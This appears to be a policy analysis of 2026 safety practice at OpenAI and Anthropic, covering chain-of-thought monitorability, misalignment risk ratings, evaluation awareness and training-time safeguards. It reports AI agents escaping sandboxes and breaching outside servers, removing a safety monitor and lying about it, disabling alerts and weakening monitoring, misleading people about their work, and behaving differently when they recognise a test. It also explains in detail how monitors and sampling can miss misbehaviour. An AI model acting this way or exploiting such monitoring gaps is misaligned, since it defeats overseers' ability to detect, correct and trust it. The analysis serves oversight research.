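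OpenAI points out that its worrying results came mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can do this but not that it tends to. That is a fair reply, but the company would have trouble checking the tendency. According to the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if a model secretly underperformed in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A misaligned model could even distort the monitorability tests, and Transformer reports that at least one OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, thinks this is happening. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. These reports don't settle whether Astra has hidden aims, but low monitorability makes the company's other evidence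 of good behaviour less convincing.

### Did a grader see the reasoning?

Under its published policy, OpenAI aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". It says Astra became less monitorable because it was more capable, not because of direct pressure. If that is right, a company could follow the policy perfectly and still lose written reasoning as a safeguard.

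The words "strong" and "directly" allow a good deal of pressure. A developer might reward the final answer for sounding careful and honest, and the habit could spread to the reasoning, because the same model writes both. A new model might also learn from text written by an older one whose reasoning had been under pressure. Staff apply a weaker form of pressure too when they find bad behaviour by reading the reasoning and then adjust the training to remove it. They may be right to do it, but each round favours misbehaviour that the monitor didn't see.

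A company could also train on the model's reasoning by accident. A grader is usually another program or AI model, and a software error could send it the whole record of a run when it should receive only the answer. The model would still learn from the resulting rewards. Because a statement of intentions can't rule this out, the company would have to search its training records for cases where a grader had access to the reasoning, and publish how many it found.

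Some training on a model's reasoning can make it easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It uses no monitor, so the model doesn't practise defeating one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful. This is evidence that lost monitorability can be recovered. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra, or on one with something to hide, but OpenAI or another company could test this.

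A ban on training the reasoning would also rule out this repair. It makes more sense to ask companies to disclose any training pressure they apply to the reasoning, whatever its purpose, and to report monitorability scores from before and after.

### What the perplexity figures add

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing how well its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict the company's own code. The figures come from base models, which have had only pre-training. They may help to predict how much reasoning a model needs to write, but they don't measure the written reasoning itself.

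The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower scores are better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37 per cent, and the recent model gave it 47 per cent.

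draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models built on better predictors can do more without writing anything down. This agrees with OpenAI's study. A company could therefore use perplexity as an early warning, since it can measure a base model before the later stages of training begin. The post asks every leading company to publish its base models' perplexity together with the length of task that the finished models can do without written reasoning.

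Perplexity can't replace a direct test, though. OpenAI says RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning after the company has measured the base model. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very close scores, despite nearly three years of progress between them. Companies also split text into pieces differently and test on different data, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may mean something else at Anthropic.

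OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to argue for common limits like those OpenAI proposed eight days later. According to The Vanguard USA, his example of what developers should achieve before crossing a limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 paper recommending that developers measure and report monitorability. Pachocki's proposed limit is the closest OpenAI has come to setting a floor, but it would restrict how well models predict text without specifying how well people must be able to monitor them.

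### One layer among several

OpenAI's main reply is that reading a model's reasoning is one of several safeguards, so the company depends less on any single one. It calls alignment its primary defence and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". Its monitors cover a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and it is studying ways to monitor activity inside the model. If one layer weakens, the company can strengthen another.

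This reply works better for released models than for models in training. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. If models become harder to monitor, the plan is therefore weakened during training, when OpenAI can least rely on alignment to compensate.

The other safeguards also have to be good enough without monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability was generally quite low when monitors saw only actions or very short reasoning. They wrote that this cast doubt on whether future AI systems could be reliably used safely under those conditions, unless monitors became much more capable. Their monitor was GPT-5, and newer ones may well do better.

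OpenAI could settle much of this by repeating its tests on Astra with the reasoning hidden from the monitors. If monitors that saw only actions caught nearly as many sabotage attempts as monitors that saw everything, the company could do without this layer. If they caught far fewer, the reasoning would matter more than the phrase "one layer among several" suggests. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, plans to examine the related claim that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable.

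### Setting a floor

OpenAI already does part of what critics ask. In April it promised to report monitorability for its future leading reasoning models, and it has released most of its tests so that other companies can use them. But the promise lasts only "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in its strategy. OpenAI could decide that it no longer is, and stop reporting it just when outsiders most wanted to see it.

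Every leading developer should use the same test across its models and publish each new model's true positive and true negative rates, with separate results for short reasoning and for models told to evade detection. When the test changes, the developer should run the new version on at least one older model. Outsiders can't do this for many models. Guan and colleagues had to leave out the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 models because their makers showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

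The companies don't yet use a common measure of monitorability. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had an AI model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models they tested did well. But the researchers say their method measures ordinary behaviour and can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor, so a high score would not answer the questions that Astra raises.

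Alongside the figure, each company should disclose any training pressure on the reasoning. It should say at which stages a grader could see the reasoning, in what share of training runs, whether this was deliberate, and how the company checked. This would reveal little of commercial value, and it would let outsiders judge whether a fall in monitorability came from greater capability, as OpenAI believes happened with Astra, or from a mistake the company could correct.

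The hardest demand is that the company state a detection rate below which it would stop relying on the reasoning. Pachocki has written that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but outsiders can't tell from "as needed" when the company has broken its promise. A company might instead require monitors to catch at least 90 per cent of sabotage attempts by a model told to evade them, with false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of honest runs. These numbers are only an example, and each company should derive its own from its safety case by working out how much misbehaviour its other safeguards could miss before the risk became unacceptable.

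A company whose model fell below the floor would have three options besides shutting it down. It could restrict what the model has access to, show that other safeguards were sufficient without the reasoning, or switch to a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Guan and colleagues found that such a model is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly and can often match its performance, but costs more to run. They call this extra cost a "monitorability tax". The company would have to choose one of these options before giving the model more freedom, and say publicly which.

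## Anthropic's finding that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment in its leading models will contribute to a catastrophe. It called this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR reviewed the argument behind the rating in October. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The questions about methodology matter mainly for future models, which Anthropic will assess in much the same way.

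The ratings appear in Risk Reports and in the alignment sections of system cards. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and, according to Zvi, include threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The alignment section of a system card describes how one new model behaved in tests and what researchers saw inside it, and explains how the results affect the argument in the Risk Report. The practice grew out of an October 2025 trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

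The rating in Anthropic's August report covers only the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. The report describes eight ways this could happen. For example, the model might do deliberately poor safety research, hide a back door in code for a future model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. A model that lies about finishing a task is misaligned too, but the lie affects this rating only if the same fault could lead to something much worse, so a low rating doesn't mean that Claude behaves well.

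### From test results to a rating

Anthropic reaches its rating in roughly five steps:

1. Staff test the model's behaviour, partly with automated audits that put Claude in invented situations, such as a chance to falsify a safety result unnoticed.
2. Researchers examine the model's internals. Their tools can sometimes show that Claude treats a situation as a test even when it hasn't written this down.
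3. Automated monitors search the records of Claude's work inside the company for signs of misbehaviour.
4. Staff judge how well the evidence supports a written argument made up of eight claims.
5. Anthropic sums up the risk in one rating.

The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment means the faults that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly:

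chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of its likelihood and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | A severe form is very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
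| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight dangers cover enough of the possibilities, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Most of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. By covert capabilities, Anthropic means the ability to deliberately evade its tests and monitors, for instance by planning sabotage without mentioning it in the written reasoning. If Claude lacks this ability, finding no sign of a hidden plan is good evidence that there isn't one.

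An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned before anyone tests it, and a safe model always passes. If Anthropic's checks would catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, a clean result reduces the chance to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = about 1 per cent

If the checks would catch only 40 per cent, the chance after the same clean result is about 6 per cent. The two figures differ only because the estimate of the model's covert capabilities has changed.

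In its case for monitoring, Anthropic expects that a model trying to do harm through internal use would have to try many times, that monitors could see many of the attempts, and that catching one would usually let staff stop the rest. If a monitor had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten attempts about 97 per cent of the time. But a model that had found a gap in the monitoring could use it for all ten attempts, and the repetition would then not raise the chance of catching it.

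Anthropic doesn't use a formula to turn the eight claims into a rating. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the process as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low. Some judgement is unavoidable, because nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Because Anthropic wrote out its claims, critics can at least challenge them one at a time.

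### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's February report rated misalignment risk "very low", and its August report raised it to "low". The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE. The Japanese technology publication ITmedia (2026) also points to tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a rival when several AI agents competed in a shared workspace.

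Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" when the evidence got worse, which counts in its favour. But it also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If the same evidence can support either rating, outsiders can't tell what separates the two, or what would raise the rating again.

The incidents also show how much the argument relies on good records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth only in August, after they had begun gathering material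 to share with METR.

The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic did not know about it when it rated misalignment risk "very low" in February. Knowing might not have changed the rating, since the incident was far from a catastrophe. But a company that treats the absence of known incidents as evidence of safety has to be sure that somebody has searched for them properly.

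Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four serious incidents and no others. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, although it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models' conduct.

### What METR questioned

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but couldn't check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

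METR (2026) had already raised its central concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly objected that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might weaken the alignment assessment.

In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The company still trusts its alignment assessment because it has stress-tested the process and thinks it works even when a model recognises some of the tests. It also argues that a severe fault would have many opportunities to show up during the assessment.

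METR objected in more detail to the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development, which concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its lack of detailed answer options, and noted that people struggle to answer questions of this kind accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

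METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but since the model's release, METR's own tests had found no sign that Opus 4.6 could do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. In response, Anthropic planned changes to its report, which METR assessed in an updated review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, likewise agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster AI progress, though Anthropic had said they hadn't. Later that month, according to Zvi, Anthropic updated its share-offering documents to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress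 it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been right about the level of risk in July but slow to notice that it was changing.

### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic could test the objection about evaluation awareness more directly than the others. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and may also hide dangerous abilities to avoid extra scrutiny or retraining.

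Models have become better at spotting tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. The newest figures come from Anthropic's system cards and use a different measure, so nobody should read them as a continuation of that rise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists them for four recent models:

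| Model | Share of audit transcripts in which awareness affected a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

For these figures, an investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a specific choice it made. A model that noticed the test but didn't act on it would score 5 or less, so Claude may recognise more tests than the table shows.

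cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. Sometimes the choice may be harmless, such as telling the user that the situation looks artificial. At other times, the model may decide not to cheat because it thinks somebody is watching.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it misbehaves in ten runs, or 1 per cent. It recognised 800 of the runs as tests and misbehaved in none of them. All ten failures must then have come from the other 200 runs:

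10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent

If real work doesn't look like a test to the model, the 5 per cent figure is a better guide to how it will behave in use than the 1 per cent figure.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so it may have had less reason to hold back. Very different models could therefore have the same overall rate of 1 per cent.

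| Effect of recognising a test | Failures in 800 recognised runs | Failures in 200 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better | 0 (0%) | 10 (5%) |
| No effect | 8 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| The model behaves worse | 10 (1.25%) | 0 (0%) |

A perfect result is also weaker evidence if the model doesn't take every run for real work. If a model has no failures in 1,000 runs that it takes for real work, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. If it takes only 200 of the runs for real work, they can only be that confident that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which is much less reassuring for a danger as serious as sabotage.

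Separating the two groups wouldn't prove that recognition caused the difference, because the tests a model recognises may also be more extreme or badly written. Researchers could run the same scenario with and without suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. They would also need to suppress some unrelated activity for comparison, in case any interference makes the model behave oddly. If the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same in every run, there would be little reason for METR's concern about that kind of test. If it rose only when the researchers suppressed recognition, Anthropic would know roughly how much its usual results understate the problem.

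This would also test an aim Anthropic sets out in its constitution, that Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic has acknowledged the wider problem with safety scores, saying in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### What a right answer is worth for the next model

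When METR agreed in May that the research risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it could draw on about three months of experience since the model's release. Anthropic has no such experience when it decides whether to release a new model, so its method has to assess the risk without it.

A series of correct ratings doesn't show that Anthropic's method would detect a dangerous model. If every model so far has been low-risk, a company that wrote "low" without testing anything would have the same record. A better check is to test the method on models that researchers have made dangerous on purpose. Anthropic has trained some misaligned models and argues that their behaviour was obvious enough for its staff to detect. It became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face in July. A more capable model might also hide its faults better than the models Anthropic trained.

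Past ratings are still some evidence about the next model. Anthropic trains its models in similar ways, so they will probably behave similarly, and it has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in the earlier ones. But this is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment, so this evidence also depends on Claim 1.

In November, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 by describing what had changed since its previous assessment. Zvi reports that the model had stronger covert capabilities, which weakened Claim 1 and the arguments that the alignment assessment would expose hidden misalignment. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" because it thought the remaining evidence was more than sufficient. Zvi likes this format, but worries that the company could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

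In the earlier example, suppose the share of misaligned models that Anthropic's checks would catch falls by 10 percentage points with each release, from 90 to 40 per cent over five releases. The risk remaining after a clean result would rise from about 1 per cent to about 6 per cent, but no single release would add much more than one point. A company that looked only at the latest change might never see a reason to raise its risk rating.

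### Deciding in advance what would change the rating

Before it tests a model, Anthropic should say which results would raise or lower the risk rating. Zvi asks what results would have changed the company's mind about its biology and cybersecurity thresholds, and the same question applies to misalignment. Anthropic might, for example, promise to raise the rating if a model told to hide sabotage evaded the company's monitors in more than 20 per cent of attempts. It might also promise to raise the rating if a model misbehaved three times as often when it did not recognise that it was being tested as when it did. The company would have to choose the real numbers and explain them.

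Tests change quickly, and a fixed rule could force Anthropic to raise the rating because of a faulty test. Anthropic could reserve the right to depart from the rule if it published its reasons. A higher rating wouldn't require Anthropic to pause, but it would make each new result harder to explain away.

The second demand is that Anthropic report results separately for runs in which the model recognised a test and runs in which it didn't. Anthropic already scores its audit transcripts for evaluation awareness, so this should require little extra work. It should publish the number of runs in each group, the misbehaviour rate in each, and the share of transcripts in which the model noticed the test without acting on it. Running the same analysis on the previous model would show whether the gap between the two misbehaviour rates was growing.

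Outside reviews should also come with a list of what the company withheld. METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), explains that METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. The redactions were much more extensive in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

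That table is a good model for reviews of misalignment risk. METR warns that some redactions can be hard to describe without revealing what they hide, but a reviewer can usually name the general type of evidence and say whether it made the risk look higher or lower. Such descriptions wouldn't satisfy everyone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Giving METR's staff wider access as embedded assessors doesn't remove that dependence.

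A list of redactions also doesn't help if the company can block the whole review. Anthropic had that power over the October review and didn't use it, but outsiders would probably never have heard of a review it had blocked. The company could keep the right to remove commercial secrets while giving up any veto over a reviewer's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for those terms whenever it requests an outside review. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust hadn't requested one for the August edition when the report came out.

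## OpenAI's safeguards during training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticises research on AI safety cases for mostly examining whether a finished model is safe to release and neglecting how developers build it. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Four months later, a model that OpenAI used only for internal research broke into Hugging Face during a test.

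People have made the same criticism of safety frameworks, which mainly cover a model's release even though the danger can arise earlier, in training, testing and internal use. These frameworks assume that a model can do little serious harm before release unless its abilities are extreme. Events at OpenAI have already tested that assumption.

### Rules for release and rules for development

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards for models at High capability "before they are deployed", and for models at Critical capability "even during the development of the covered system".

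OpenAI did require security controls while it was developing a model at High, and a model at High for cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

But a company can test a model's hacking skills without releasing it or giving it to large numbers of employees. On a natural reading, the framework required security controls for such a test but not the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, had a similar gap, because the company applied its risk process to models released externally and only "in some cases internally".

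OpenAI also defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, so OpenAI may have complied fully with its framework in July. That would make the incident better evidence for the criticism, because it would show a gap in the rules rather than a violation that stricter enforcement might have been enough to address.

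The stricter rules for Critical models weren't ready when OpenAI needed them. In 2025, the company had said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still planning the update. The rule had some effect, since OpenAI held back many of Astra's training and test jobs until they met stricter security requirements, but the company was working out what the rule required as it went along.

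### The escapes in July and September

The July incident began in a cybersecurity test during which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Agents running on the research model escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained login credentials there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

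OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, shows that the gap was wider than one test. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on RL training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest activities. It admitted that the monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". (Inference means running a model to produce output.)

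This admission settles the factual part of the criticism. OpenAI thought monitoring important enough to use for some internal work, but didn't use it for a test in which agents were practising attacks on computer systems. The admission doesn't show that monitoring would have prevented the break-in, since someone would still have had to see the alert and stop the test in time.

In another report from July, OpenAI described a problem that arose during ordinary internal use of a model designed for long tasks. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model while staff built new safeguards.

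The second escape happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

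According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and people were confused about whether it should stop. Somebody stopped it manually two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that after an alert about a critical security breach, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert counted as critical, they took about five times as long as OpenAI had said they should.

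### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first changes, in August, were to isolation and monitoring. It required stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code, and designed its network controls so that one compromised part would not be enough to give a model internet access. It also required monitoring for all RL training and tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitors needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity they checked.

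In its guidelines for safety cases, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The technical guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

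- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up training tasks that a model could exploit and penalise attempts to exploit them. They should track how often the model recognises a test, and set levels that would block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and networks, using versions of the model taken from the training run. They should also test every service that the model could touch.
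- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should aim to catch nearly all misaligned actions and alert somebody on call. Developers should keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

OpenAI also wrote guidelines for investigating incidents and running projects safely. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of training should answer for the safety case and any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, since another model may have learned from it.

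These proposals are specific, and an outsider with access could check most of them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubted that they would be enough but thought that fully carrying them out would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today".

But the guidelines covered only RL training, not internal or external deployment. They might not have covered the July incident that led OpenAI to write them, because it happened in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI filled much of this gap in November. It now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, including tests. The plan it published on 18 November also covers internal use and public release.

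| Change | Does it cover RL training? | Does it cover separate tests? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory monitoring (18 August) | Yes, when a model at Sol's level or above uses tools | Yes, on the same terms | For Astra, whenever it uses tools |
| Safety-case guidelines (28 September) | Yes | No | No |
| Approved safety case for each research job (9 November) | Yes, when a model works as an agent | Yes, on the same terms | No |
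| Safeguards at every stage (18 November) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including monitoring of all uses with tools |

The November plan still leaves OpenAI some discretion. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient, but doesn't say which decisions must go to the group. Meeting a demand for a fixed rule would put little burden on the company.

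### How the new monitors work

On 29 October, OpenAI described its monitoring in more detail. Simple detectors first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an AI investigator can examine the full history of a suspicious case. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's records with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

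Each layer costs more to run than the one before, so OpenAI uses the early layers to choose which cases to examine more closely. The early layers have to catch almost everything, because an action they dismiss may never reach the investigator. To reduce this risk, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the detectors did not flag. It sends all activity from frontier RL runs and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

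The random sample is a sensible precaution but a slow way to find rare events. If the detectors missed ten dangerous actions, a 5 per cent sample would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling is more useful for discovering that the detectors often miss something than for stopping a particular escape.

A monitor also has to receive the activity it is supposed to read. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex activity that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that another flaw could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI has since reported fixing most of the flaws, but the reviewers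 had not verified the fixes.

Gaps in coverage reduce the share of misbehaviour that OpenAI can expect to catch:

share caught = share of activity monitored × share of monitored misbehaviour flagged

If the company monitored 90 per cent of activity and its monitors flagged 80 per cent of the misbehaviour they saw, it would catch 72 per cent overall. The figure would be lower if misbehaviour were concentrated in the unmonitored part, as it might be if agents looked for gaps. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring or turned off alerts, and that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for why (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

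Monitoring also depends on staff being able to respond to alerts. False alarms are common enough that only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour. For most other work, OpenAI sends alerts during working hours, and at the end of October it had switched alerts off for internal Codex use. This is understandable, because staff woken by false alarms every night will start to ignore them. But it means OpenAI can monitor an activity without anyone being ready to act on what the monitors find.

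If monitors flag a training example, OpenAI neither changes the reward nor removes the example, to avoid teaching the model to hide its hacks. A hack that the monitor detects but the grader misses can therefore still earn a reward. Developers can repair the faulty task instead, which is safer than penalising the model's reasoning but takes time while the run continues.

### Why a replay is weaker evidence than a new incident

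OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. An alert at that point in July would have given staff more than 30 hours to prevent the agents from breaching Hugging Face.

| | July, as it happened | July, replayed | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors for misaligned behaviour | Off | On, reading recorded activity | On, reading live activity |
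| First alert after the escape | None from these monitors | After about 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Start of human review | Not applicable | A replay can't show this | 3 minutes after the alert |
| End of the run | After the breach | A replay can't show this | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

The replay is useful because it tests whether OpenAI's monitors now catch the July agents they previously missed. If the monitors still missed those agents, OpenAI would have learned very little from the incident. But OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying that incident, so success on the replay provides little evidence of how they would handle one that nobody has studied.

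Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the expanded monitors are equally likely to be good, catching 90 per cent of new escapes, or poor, catching 30 per cent. Suppose also that even poor monitors would catch the July incident in a replay, because OpenAI knew all about it. If the monitors pass the replay, the chance that they are good is still 50 per cent.

If the monitors catch a new escape, the chance that they are good rises to:

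0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 per cent

If they catch a second, unrelated escape, it rises to 90 per cent.

A replay has other weaknesses. The recorded agents can't react to the monitors, whereas live agents might change their behaviour if they noticed them. A single alert can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every action would also pass the replay. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI has also tested the monitors on simulated attacks and invented records, but did not publish their detection rates.

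The September alert is much better evidence. The escape was real and unplanned, and the monitors caught it twice as fast as they caught the agents in the replay. But it was another escape from a sandbox to the internet, so it does not show that the monitors would detect something slower and less obvious, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research.

The September incident is also only one case. Outsiders hear only about escapes that somebody noticed, so they don't know how many others the monitors missed. Staged escapes avoid this problem because the people who plan them know how many there were.

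A convincing test would therefore use new escapes, designed by people outside the monitoring team and mixed into ordinary work without warning. Some should happen outside working hours. If monitors caught only 90 per cent of such escapes, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so a perfect score on 29 varied cases would be good evidence that they catch more than 90 per cent, at least of the kinds tested. OpenAI should publish the false-alarm rate with the result.

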